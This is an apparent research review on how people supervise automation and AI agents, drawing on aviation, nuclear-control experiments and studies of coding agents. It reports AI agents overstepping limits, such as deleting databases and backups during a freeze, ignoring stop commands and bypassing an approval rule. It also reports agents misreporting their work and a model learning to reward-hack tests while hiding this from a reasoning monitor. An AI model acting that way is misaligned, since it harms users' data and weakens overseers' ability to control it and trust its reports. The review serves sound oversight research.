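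Of the kinds of information tested, the agent's reasons have the best record of helping supervisors, but adding a little more information can undo the benefit. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, had people supervise a convoy of three vehicles while a software agent recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third group saw the recommendation, the reason and how long ago the report had arrived.

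People who saw the reason accepted fewer bad recommendations than people who saw only the recommendation. Adding the age of the report cancelled most of this benefit, and people no longer accepted significantly fewer bad recommendations than those who saw no reason. Fog reported an hour ago may or may not have cleared, and Wright and colleagues concluded that this ambiguity encouraged complacency. The group that saw all three pieces of information nevertheless had the highest trust.

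In a second experiment, participants also received information about conditions on the alternative route. The agent's reasons then had little effect on complacency, and differences between participants seemed to matter more. Reasons may be most useful when they include information about the situation that operators could not otherwise see.

Showing operators the automation's uncertainty has had mixed results. It helped Mercado's participants reject bad plans. But Bhaskara describes another experiment in which people monitoring a robotic member of an infantry squad understood it best when the display showed its reasons and predicted outcomes. Adding information about its uncertainty did not improve their understanding further.

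The Australian study with 131 students also tested a simpler signal. For about half of the students, the aid labelled each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", which they had learned in training meant 90 or 60 percent. The labels made no overall difference to accuracy. When the aid was only somewhat confident, the students rejected more of its bad advice but also more of its good advice.

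Advice that is right 60 percent of the time is still worth following unless you have found a specific mistake, so the label only helps people who respond by checking the advice. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) found a benefit when they gave pilots similar information about an aid for dealing with ice on an aircraft. Their aid was right only 25 percent of the time when its confidence was low, so pilots could do well by simply rejecting that advice.

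Where information appears also seems to matter. Skraaning and Jamieson, who had run the disputed control-room study of degrees of automation, tested transparency in three full-scale simulator experiments with licensed nuclear operators (*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, 2019). One kind of transparency showed what the automation was doing to individual pieces of equipment, and the other showed what an agent running the whole plant was doing.

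van de Merwe and colleagues summarise the results. In the first two experiments, the screens showed automatic activity next to the equipment concerned. Operators found the task less complex, responded faster to disturbances and detected more deviations in the plant. In the second experiment, the automation also gave spoken messages, and operators rated their own awareness higher when these explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

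In the third experiment, the agent started up the plant from cold while the operators watched, ready to step in. Two additional screens listed the agent's current step, its alerts, and its past and ongoing actions. With these screens, the operators did no better, detected fewer deviations, and checked the plant less. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators may not have had enough attention to monitor both the plant and the agent, and that the separate screens drew them away from the plant.

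The third experiment changed both the kind of automation and the position of the information, so it does not show which change caused the poor result. Still, of these experiments, it is the closest to supervising a machine that carries out a long job by itself. It suggests that a log of everything the agent does can distract the operator from the work they are supposed to protect.

### Skilled operators and busy ones

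Twelve of the 17 experiments in the systematic review used students or other non-experts. Experts may need less explanation, or they may be able to get more out of it. The nuclear experiments support the second possibility for displays built into the normal screens, as does a study of ships' navigators.

That study forms part of van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. Van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what they need to know to avoid a collision, then developed the displays in workshops with five navigators. In the final experiment, 34 navigators supervised a system designed to steer ships clear of each other. Transparency affected their awareness and task performance, which van de Merwe counts in its favour, but it did not affect their workload. The careful preparation may have mattered as much as the navigators'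 experience, since few of the student experiments began by asking what working operators look for.

Even among people with similar training, some use a detailed display better than others. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) compared people who could direct their attention well with people who found this harder. Both groups performed the unmanned-vehicle task with no, medium or high transparency. More transparency improved accuracy only for the first group.

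Reminding people to be careful doesn't seem to help. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some participants received a message telling them to take their time and check the display whenever their trust in the aid appeared too high or too low. The transparent display improved accuracy, but the messages did not, either alone or combined with the display.

Workload may limit the benefits more than skill does. Tatasciore and colleagues note that transparency has not protected people from the effects of additional tasks or severe time pressure. Most experiments that found no increase in workload gave participants one main job and enough time to read the screen.

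A recent US Army study, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), tested busier operators and found a clear drawback. The researchers had 24 Army aviators perform four simulated tasks at once. Automation could take over some of the work based on a computer model of the aviator's workload. The researchers varied whether the display showed the automation's state and reasons, and whether the aviator handed over tasks or the system took them.

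The transparent display increased the aviators' workload and made them worse at handling several tasks at once. With the opaque display, they understood the situation better and predicted what would happen next more accurately. Choosing when to hand over a task helped them keep track of the situation and rely on the automation more appropriately. The best combination was an opaque display with a voluntary handoff, and the worst was a transparent display with a forced one.

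Vogl and colleagues therefore recommend hiding the automation's state and reasons by default in demanding flights, and showing them on request or only in certain phases. One experiment with one display is not enough to justify that as a rule, and a simpler display might have burdened the aviators less. But the finding deserves more weight than its sample size suggests, because the participants were the kind of people who would use such a system and were about as busy as real operators can be.

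Tatasciore and colleagues let students choose between the plain and the detailed display, but the students' decisions were no more accurate than with either display alone. They chose the detailed display on only 41 percent of missions, and tended to do so when a mission looked difficult.

The students did not ask for detail more often when a mistake would cost them more money, either. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which higher stakes led people to check more and reject more bad advice, so the effect of stakes is unsettled. Operators also have to suspect a problem before they request an explanation, and the hardest failures to catch are those that raise no suspicion.

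Current evidence for transparency is strongest when operators have one main task, are judging a machine's proposals, and have time to check them, and weakest when they already have several tasks and must also monitor the machine.

### Rare failures and long use

The machines in the recommendation experiments failed far more often than most automation people rely on. Mercado's participants received nine wrong recommendations in 24 missions. The 131 Australian students received 50 each in a two-hour session. By comparison, investigators knew of only one dive like the one on Qantas flight 72 in 28 million flight hours.

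The students also knew that the aid made mistakes, and after every mission they learned whether it had been right. An operator at work may go months without seeing an error, and may never find out about the ones that did no harm. If people check less when they expect fewer errors, as the experiment on reliability suggests, these studies probably overstate how much a transparent display would help an operator catch a rare failure.

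Transparency could also help operators more after long use. Tatasciore's students were still improving when the experiment ended, and in the second experiment the detailed display had a clearer advantage in the last block of missions than in the first. After a year, an operator might read such a display at a glance and immediately notice when something was missing, or might have stopped looking at it. A two-hour experiment cannot distinguish between these outcomes.

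Researchers have good reason to make the automation fail often in their experiments. If each participant sees only one failure, each provides only one observation of how people respond, so the experiment needs many more participants. The air traffic experiment in which the automation failed only once needed 192, and it would be much harder to find that many licensed controllers or nuclear operators. It might be easier to add occasional simulated failures to the routine training of people who already use a transparent display, and compare them with colleagues who use an ordinary one.

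## How far does the comparison between aircraft automation and AI agents hold?

The comparison with aircraft gives good reasons to show people what an AI agent has done and to let them stop it, but it is a weaker guide to explaining why the agent acted as it did. Cockpit displays take their information from the aircraft's systems, whereas an agent's explanation is text written by a model, which can leave out the real reasons for the agent's choice.

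### The argument from the cockpit

In its strongest form, the argument runs like this:

1. If safety depends on a person supervising a machine, that person must be able to notice when it is going wrong and stop it in time.
2. Capable, motivated operators have often failed to do this when the machine's actions were hard to see, its alerts were missing or confusing, or its override was only partial.
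3. They failed because of limits that all people share, such as limited attention and incomplete knowledge, and not because of anything peculiar to aircraft.
4. People who supervise AI agents have the same limits, and agents act between one check and the next, sometimes with effects that nobody can reverse.
5. Developers cannot yet make agents so reliable, or restrict their authority so tightly, that supervision stops mattering.
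6. Therefore, agents that depend on human supervision should show what they are doing, alert people when something is wrong, and yield when overruled.

The conclusion does not cover systems that nobody has to supervise, such as stability control.

Applying findings about aircraft automation to AI agents depends on the claim that operators fail because of limits all people share. The experiments with students and pilots support this claim fairly well for attention but less well for understanding, because what a person needs to understand depends on the machine.

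Two radiologists made an early version of the argument. In a 2020 commentary, John Mongan and Marc Kohli of the University of California, San Francisco, drew five lessons from the 737 MAX for their own field, which HealthExec's *2 plane crashes, 5 warning points for AI-eager radiology* summarises:

1. A system that malfunctions can be worse than having no system.
2. Connecting an algorithm to its inputs and outputs takes as much care as developing it, and the system should cross-check its inputs.
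3. People who work with the system need to know that it exists, how it should behave and how it is likely to fail.
4. A system that starts actions by itself should clearly alert users when it does so, and should have a simple, fast and lasting override.
5. Regulation is necessary but may not be sufficient, especially when regulators delegate reviews to people with a conflict of interest.

Diagnostic Imaging reports Mongan's example of the first lesson, a program that ranks scans by urgency. If the program gives urgent scans high numbers but the hospital's worklist puts low numbers first, the sickest patients go to the bottom of the list.

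The fourth lesson is the most relevant to agents. Most radiology software in 2020 only advised a human, so Mongan and Kohli were warning about systems that hospitals might buy later, whereas agents already start actions by themselves.

MCAS followed fixed rules, although HealthExec calls it an AI application. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) notes this and still draws similar lessons for the most advanced AI models. The argument doesn't depend on MCAS being AI. Mongan and Kohli's emphasis on both crews being wholly unaware of MCAS is a bigger problem, because Boeing had told airlines about the system before the second crash.

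In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz start from Bainbridge's work on automation rather than the 737 MAX. They take four problems from aviation: people monitor machines poorly, struggle to take over, lose skills, and trust the output too much. They like the term "co-pilot" because it implies that the human stays in command and is ultimately responsible. But they concede that human control does not always improve results, and they accept looser supervision when the stakes are low and people understand the AI's behaviour well. Their position is therefore easier to defend than a requirement that people supervise everything an AI does.

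*Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include members of Lufthansa's flight safety department, applies the comparison to medicine. The paper describes a "golden rule" that pilots should understand at all times what the automation is doing. Pilots who lose track should reduce the automation step by step, or switch it off, until they understand the situation again. The paper also cites a study of doctors who regularly used AI to look for precancerous growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without it, their detection rate was 6 percentage points lower.

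In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) compare the companies instead of the machines. They argue that AI developers, like Boeing, face commercial pressure, take false comfort from past success, divide up safety information, and largely check their own work. This comparison holds despite most of the differences between a cockpit and a chat window, but it supports independent checks on developers more than better displays for users. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the three famous disasters they rely on cannot show how often such pressures end in failure.

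### Opaque corrections by AI systems

In September 2025, ChatGPT began answering some emotional messages with a different model from the one the user had chosen. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that OpenAI was testing a safety system that switched models for one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active "when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The Decoder reported that users received no notice of a switch between models, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* added that they could not turn the switching off. One user in the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth* found the answering model's name by hovering over a tiny icon. In human-factors terms, the icon was a display users could check, but not an alert. Turley's statement explained the switching but did not promise a clearer notice.

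OpenAI was more open about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. When automated monitors detected suspicious cybersecurity activity, they rerouted the requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, developers could see in the request logs which model had answered. When the rerouting began, only the newest test version of the command-line program displayed a message about the switch. OpenAI said its other programs would do so within days, and it let users regain access by verifying their identity.

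The clearest case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. According to its system card, a 319-page safety document, Fable would deliberately give worse answers to requests about developing advanced AI models, and users would not see this limit. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the methods, which included "prompt modification", meaning that Anthropic would alter the user's request before the model answered it, and pushing the model's internal processing in a chosen direction. By contrast, Anthropic openly redirected requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model.

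Anthropic estimated that its covert limit on Claude Fable 5's capabilities would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). If the limit affected all users equally, someone who sent 100 requests a day would encounter it about once a month. But it was aimed at people who build AI models, who would have encountered it far more often. They could not have told a weakened answer from an ordinary mistake, and might have spent days looking for the cause in their own work.

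Anthropic had a reason for secrecy that has no counterpart in aviation. It wanted to hinder people who break its terms by using Claude to build competing models, and people who see a refusal can reword their request. Pilots and aircraft manufacturers both want the aircraft to land safely, whereas an AI company may see some of its users as opponents. Human-factors principles offer little guidance for that situation. But the hidden limit would also have affected users whom the software flagged by mistake, and they would not have known to complain.

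After an outcry from researchers and developers, Anthropic apologised the next day and said it would make the limit visible. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the system. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that such a request now goes to a less capable model, and that users see a notice of the switch and a label showing which model answered. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses and they choose what to do.

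Agents have made unseen changes that were harder to undo. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 documented incidents. In one, a user asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. In another, Google's Antigravity was supposed to clear one project's cache but deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used the agent OpenClaw, compares their experience of it writing files or sending emails without warning to automation surprises in cockpits.

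Some agents do tell the user what they have done, but only afterwards. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database for a company founder's live service during an explicit freeze on changes, then reported the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones, which limits the damage an agent can do even when nobody is watching it.

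The hidden rewriting of a request fits the definition of an opaque correction exactly. The loss of the photographs fits it less well, because it was closer to a clean-up that went too far. In both cases, the user did not know about the change when it happened.

### How agents differ from aircraft automation

MCAS did one thing, while an agent might order groceries and edit a database on the same day, which makes a good display harder to design. Pilots can judge much of a flight from a few readings, such as speed and altitude, but no similar set of readings covers everything an agent might do. Aircraft systems also have stated limits. For example, Ong and colleagues explain that pilots may not use automatic landing when the crosswind exceeds a certified maximum. They consider it an open question whether engineers can give generative AI such clear limits.

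Open-ended tasks also give people more reason to see what the machine is doing. One journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Agents went beyond what the user had asked in 261 of the incidents Wang and colleagues studied.

The same study gives sceptics of transparency some support, since it classified only 38 of the 695 incidents as cases in which users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next. That count does not show how common the problem is, because incident records often leave out what the user could see. The search also seems to have missed about 230 relevant incidents, judging by a sample of the records it did not select. Still, a better display would not have prevented every failure. The Replit agent, for example, made changes despite clear instructions not to.

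Engineers can list many of the ways an aircraft system might fail and write a checklist for each. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that nobody can do this for agents, because developers build them to work out their own steps. This weakens the case for specific alerts, since designers can only build an alarm for a condition they have anticipated, and strengthens the case for an override that works whatever the cause, as the cutout switches did on the earlier Lion Air flight. But engineers' lists of aircraft failures also have gaps, as Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS showed.

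Pilots also have far more training than most people who use agents. According to Ong and colleagues, the European Union requires pilots to spend 48 hours in a simulator every three years, whereas anyone with a subscription can supervise an agent. An untrained user may not understand a detailed display or know how to take over, but also depends more on what the screen shows. The transparency experiments may apply better to these users than to pilots, because most participants were students or other non-experts, although the researchers had taught them the task.

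Agents often work for hours, while the 737 MAX crews had minutes at most to solve their problem. The extra time favours transparency, because displays seem to help most when people have time to read them. An agent is also easier to stop safely. A pilot who switches off the automation must still fly the aircraft, whereas stopping an agent partway through a desktop clean-up usually just leaves the job unfinished.

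But a long task doesn't guarantee time to react. A coding agent in the program Cursor deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. A user who checks once an hour would find out too late, even with a clear display. The user needs an agent that asks first or that can't delete backups at all. Stop commands don't always work either. Another agent, built on OpenClaw, kept deleting emails after its user had repeatedly told it to stop.

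Aircraft change slowly because regulators must approve the changes. The redesigned 737 MAX took 20 months to return to service. AI companies can change a product overnight, and users may not know what changed. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, its coding agent, that led to six weeks of complaints. Each change affected different users at different times, so users reported very different symptoms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). One change lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays, but Anthropic reversed it about a month later, after users said they preferred the slower setting.

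Frequent updates make users' past experience with a system less reliable, so users have a greater need to know what has changed. But frequent updates also let developers fix mistakes sooner. Anthropic abandoned Fable's hidden limit within a day of releasing the model, whereas Boeing put off fixing its broken "AOA Disagree" alert for years. The slow approval process for aircraft also did not ensure that the people who approved MCAS understood it.

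An airline crew supervises one aircraft, although it contains many automatic systems. An agent product may combine several models that plan, act and check results. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such systems can fail when one agent does not pass on information another needs. The user may see none of this, but showing all of it could make things worse, as extra screens seemed to do for the nuclear operators. Having many agents is therefore a reason to favour good alerts and a record that people can search afterwards over a detailed running commentary.

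### Could agents make changes unseen?

Fable's original hidden limit and an agent with free access to someone's files both do badly on the six conditions for safe unseen correction.

| Condition | Fable 5's hidden limit | Agent with access to files |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong correction leaves a problem the operator can solve | Doubtful, because the user does not know there is a problem | Yes if there is a backup; often no if the deletion is permanent |
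| One bad input cannot trigger it | Unclear | No guarantee, since one misread request may be enough |
| It serves the operator's aim at that moment | No, it works against the request | Usually, but the agent can misjudge the aim |
| It rarely acts when it should not | About 0.03% of traffic affected, but the share of mistakes is unknown | Unknown |
| The operator can easily get control back | Only by suspecting the limit and using another model | Varies; some agents have ignored commands to stop |
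| The operator can find out that it exists and is working | Only from the system card, and not for a particular answer | Varies by product |

An agent may meet the conditions for one action but not the next. If it corrects a spelling mistake in a document and the software keeps the earlier version, nobody needs an alert. But the same agent could then delete the document and its backups.

An agent has no equivalent of the yaw damper's mechanical stop. Its authority depends largely on its permissions, which may be much broader than the task requires. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took one of Amazon's cloud services offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. A clearer display might have helped the engineer, but narrower permissions would have helped even if nobody was monitoring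 the agent.

### A reading and a written account

Cables connect the trim wheel in a 737's cockpit to the stabiliser, so the wheel turns when the stabiliser moves. Pilots may misunderstand the movement, but the wheel does not turn unless the stabiliser has moved.

Other indicators are less direct. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, a relief valve stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had been signaled to close, and operators assumed it had closed. But engineers knew exactly what the light measured and could fix the problem by measuring the valve's position instead.

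Some of the information about an agent works like the trim wheel. The software around the model can record which files it opened, which commands it ran and what it bought, regardless of what the model writes about them. Anthropic's label on a rerouted answer also comes from the system that switches models. ChatGPT is supposed to name the active model when asked, but this is weaker evidence because a model writes the answer, and models cannot reliably identify themselves unless the company gives them that information.

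An agent's reasons are harder to make transparent. Norman wanted an autopilot that would comment on its work as a good first officer does, and agents can now do this fluently. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text is itself model output and may omit some of what influenced the result, even though it looks like a record of the decision. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents can also give users misleading reports that conceal failures.

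*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measures how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something important. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to that answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent.

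At those rates, an explanation that does not mention a hint tells you very little. Suppose a model uses a hint in half of its answers, mentions it in 25 percent of those, and never mentions a hint it did not use. If the reasoning contains no mention of a hint, the probability that the model used one is

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 0.43.

Reading the explanation reduced the probability only from 50 to 43 percent. If the explanation does mention the hint, the reader learns much more.

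The test may understate how useful written reasoning is for longer tasks. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it, but on a difficult task it may need the written steps to reach the answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this later in 2025 with hints that took real work to use. The written reasoning then almost always showed that the model had used them.

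OpenAI researchers found that reading a model's reasoning also helped catch cheating (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). The model had learned to pass programming tests without solving the problems. A second model that could read this reasoning caught 95 percent of the cheating, while a monitor that saw only the first model's actions caught 60 percent. If the monitor that read the reasoning never raised a false alarm, the calculation above would give about 5 percent instead of 43.

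Monitoring a model's written reasoning only works if developers don't penalise the model for what it writes there. When the OpenAI researchers penalised the model for writing about its cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Cockpit indicators don't have this weakness, because a trim wheel can't be trained to stay still while the stabiliser moves.

A broader OpenAI evaluation, *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), again found that monitors did better with access to the reasoning than with only actions and final answers, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Companies have since replaced the models in all these studies, so the exact percentages may not apply to current agents. Better reasoning won't necessarily make the accounts more accurate. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which efforts to improve models' reasoning increased "tool hallucination", which includes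 inventing tools and misstating what real tools returned.

Developers can also benefit from this monitoring much more than users can. They can have another model read every line of an agent's reasoning, whereas a person would struggle to keep up with so much text. Some users cannot read the full reasoning because Anthropic blocks requests that try to extract it from its Fable models. These users have to rely on the developer to notice a problem and tell them.

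## What happens when people supervise AI agents at work?

People who supervise AI agents put most of their effort into preparing the task and checking the result. They rarely watch the agent while it works, and they approve nearly everything it asks permission to do. Most of the evidence comes from software developers, the heaviest users of agents so far. It shows fairly clearly that people check very little, but it is harder to say whether they should check more, because most of the studies could not measure how often the agents were wrong.

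### Before, during and after a run

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents that write software. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the developers had at least seven years of programming experience, and all but one used agents several times a week.

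Before a run, the developers set limits and wrote standing instructions. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default settings. They then drafted a plan with the agent and split the job into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer learned to do this after an agent made an important technical decision in one part of a project, forgot it hours later and made a different one.

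Participants rarely watched the agent during a run. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted, and the few who did only skimmed it. They noticed problems through indirect signs, such as a run taking unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was workable because the tasks were small and the agent soon finished. Catching a mistake midway did not always help. One developer found that the agent did not get back on track after a correction, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

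People did most of their checking after the agent had finished its work. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions based on how the code worked. But code is harder to review when someone else wrote it, and another developer spent quite a while working out how to change something as small as a font size. Each correction also meant another full review, since the agent might have altered something else at the same time.

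To cope with this, the developers had adopted four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done. One participant, who read the plan and the result, said "I don't care what it does in between."
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output, the agent's reasons and its summary of changes, and expected problems to stand out.
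- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading lines that "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. Tests are a reasonable substitute for reading code if someone has checked the tests. Trusting the agent on an unfamiliar subject is harder to defend, because the developer is unlikely to notice its mistakes.

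Interviews cannot measure how often participants missed an error because they took a shortcut. The participants were also experts who worked at well-funded companies and gave their agents small tasks. People who have less experience, or whose agents run for hours, may find oversight harder.

### A right answer from the wrong method

A case from a computational biology laboratory shows how an agent can pass a test without doing the work properly. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a team of biologists and computer scientists testing agents on ordinary research tasks. The team ran each agent under fixed conditions, then examined its output and the record of its actions.

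One task used videos of fruit flies near a small light that switched on and off. Tracking software had estimated how fast each fly moved in each frame, and the agent had to compare the speeds with the light on and off. The laboratory's rule was to calculate an average for each fly first, then average those results across the group.

The agent produced a tidy file, and its numbers fell within the range the team had set for a correct answer. When the researchers traced its steps, they found that it had skipped the averages for individual flies and used one fly with a lot of labelled data to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

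Suppose the light makes five flies speed up by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 millimetres per second, an average of 4. An agent that picks the fourth fly gets the right answer by luck, while one that picks the fifth gets 10. Neither result shows how much the flies differ, which a biologist needs to know to judge whether the light had a real effect.

Passi and Singh call the distance between what a person asks for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. The agent turns a goal into a plan and then the plan into actions, and it can make mistakes at either step. With the flies, the goal was appropriate and the final numbers were acceptable, so the problem was visible only in the record of the agent's actions.

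They argue that a person needs four things to oversee an agent effectively:

- **Knowledge** of what the agent can do, where it tends to fail, and how the job should be done.
- **Observation** of its intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its output.
- **Control** over what it may do, such as which tools and data it can use.
- **Intervention** in time to stop or repair a failure.

The last of these depends on the others. Someone who saw only the tidy file could have rejected it, but would have had no reason to. Passi and Singh found that the products they observed offered ways to intervene, and sometimes to control the agent, but did much less to support knowledge and observation. They point out that adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of the agent's work.

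A complete record of what AI agents did may be too long to be usable. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer the question.

The fly case shows that this kind of failure can happen, but one case cannot show how common it is. The researchers were also studying the agents, so they had the time and expertise to trace each step. Someone who only wanted the fly speeds might well have accepted the tidy file without checking how the agents produced it.

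### Failures that people do not expect to notice

A much larger collection of complaints suggests that the developers' first shortcut is risky too. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to find 6,623 failures, in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect, and they sorted these into 23 kinds.

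In 763 of these cases, the agent departed from what was expected, such as a plan the user had approved. In another 679, it misreported what it had done. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had updated that file. A developer who relies on the plan or the agent's summary could miss either kind of failure. But Reddit users are more likely to post about unusual or annoying experiences, so these numbers do not measure how often agents fail.

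Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read short scenarios about five of 23 kinds of failure, said whether they had experienced them, and rated how serious and how noticeable they were. Kinds rated more serious were generally rated less noticeable (rank correlation −0.61). Bypassing a security control, for example, was rated among the most serious and least noticeable.

The correlation describes people's opinions about the scenarios, and a failure may seem more serious simply because it sounds hidden. The survey also could capture only failures that people knew about. Five of the 17 people asked about bypassed security controls said this had happened to them, and it may have happened to some of the other 12 without their noticing.

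People can forget failures they have noticed until something reminds them. At the start of the survey, only 36 of the 73 respondents could describe a specific example of the failures the researchers were studying, and together their answers covered 14 of the 23 types. After they read the scenarios, each type was familiar to at least one respondent from experience. A company that asks its staff what goes wrong with their agents, without giving examples, will probably hear about only some of the failures they have seen.

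### Approving almost everything

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93 percent.

The same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. A plan describes the whole job in ordinary language before the work begins. Permission requests may arrive dozens of times a day, interrupt the work and consist mostly of code. People who receive many of them tend to stop paying close attention, which Anthropic and others call approval fatigue.

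Two smaller sources support this explanation. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request did not explain enough. Some reports involved both problems. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but does not show what the script will do.

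The best test of whether people notice a dangerous request comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent caught the command early in a session, but only about 5 percent did after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, so most of them were recognisable as dangerous.

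Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would not damage anything of their own. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who had already answered 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start.

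Even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would still approve more than half. In a separate experiment by Yan, summarised in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. They explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

### How supervision changes with experience

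Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026 to compare new and experienced users of Claude Code. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without asking for approval | About 20% | More than 40% |
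| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each action, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. If so, people who check fewer actions may still be supervising actively.

Other explanations also fit. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that its default settings push new users towards approving each action. Someone approving actions one by one can also object by refusing a request, so they have less need to interrupt. Comparing new and experienced users who had all turned approvals off would be more informative. People still using the product after 750 sessions may also have differed from the others from the start.

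Users interrupt agents for various reasons, not only because they caught a mistake. In about 32 percent of interruptions, they supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

Human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex. Among customers who build their own products on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. The true figures are probably lower, because a model classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes less practical as a task gets longer, even though more may go wrong.

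### Complacency or justified trust?

A high approval rate does not prove complacency. If 97 percent of requests are safe, a perfect supervisor will approve 97 percent of them.

A simple calculation shows what else matters. It is worth checking a request if

p × d × L > c,

where p is the probability that the request is harmful, d is the probability that the check will reveal this, L is the time the harm would cost, and c is the time the check takes.

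Suppose a check takes ten seconds and catches half of all harmful requests, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. If the harm would take eight hours to repair, each check saves an average of 1.4 seconds, so it isn't worth doing. If the harm is to a customer database that would take 200 hours to repair, each check saves an average of 36 seconds and is well worth doing. Approving everything without checking could therefore be sensible in a prototype but reckless in a live service.

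By the same calculation, if tired users catch only 5 percent of harmful requests, a check saves just 3.6 seconds even when the database is at risk. It then makes sense for them to stop reading the requests, but the database is no safer. Evidence that people are behaving rationally therefore doesn't show that their supervision works.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 developers and surveyed 115. The developers said that how closely they checked an agent's actions depended on trust, the importance of the task, the consequences of the action and how much time they had. A quick approval can be justified when the stakes are low, but a deadline doesn't make a command safer. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn software companies against treating repeated approvals as a sign of a stable preference.

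Several kinds of data could help distinguish complacency from justified trust:

- **Planted mistakes.** A company could occasionally insert a harmless imitation of a dangerous request into real work. It would also need to count the good requests that people refuse.
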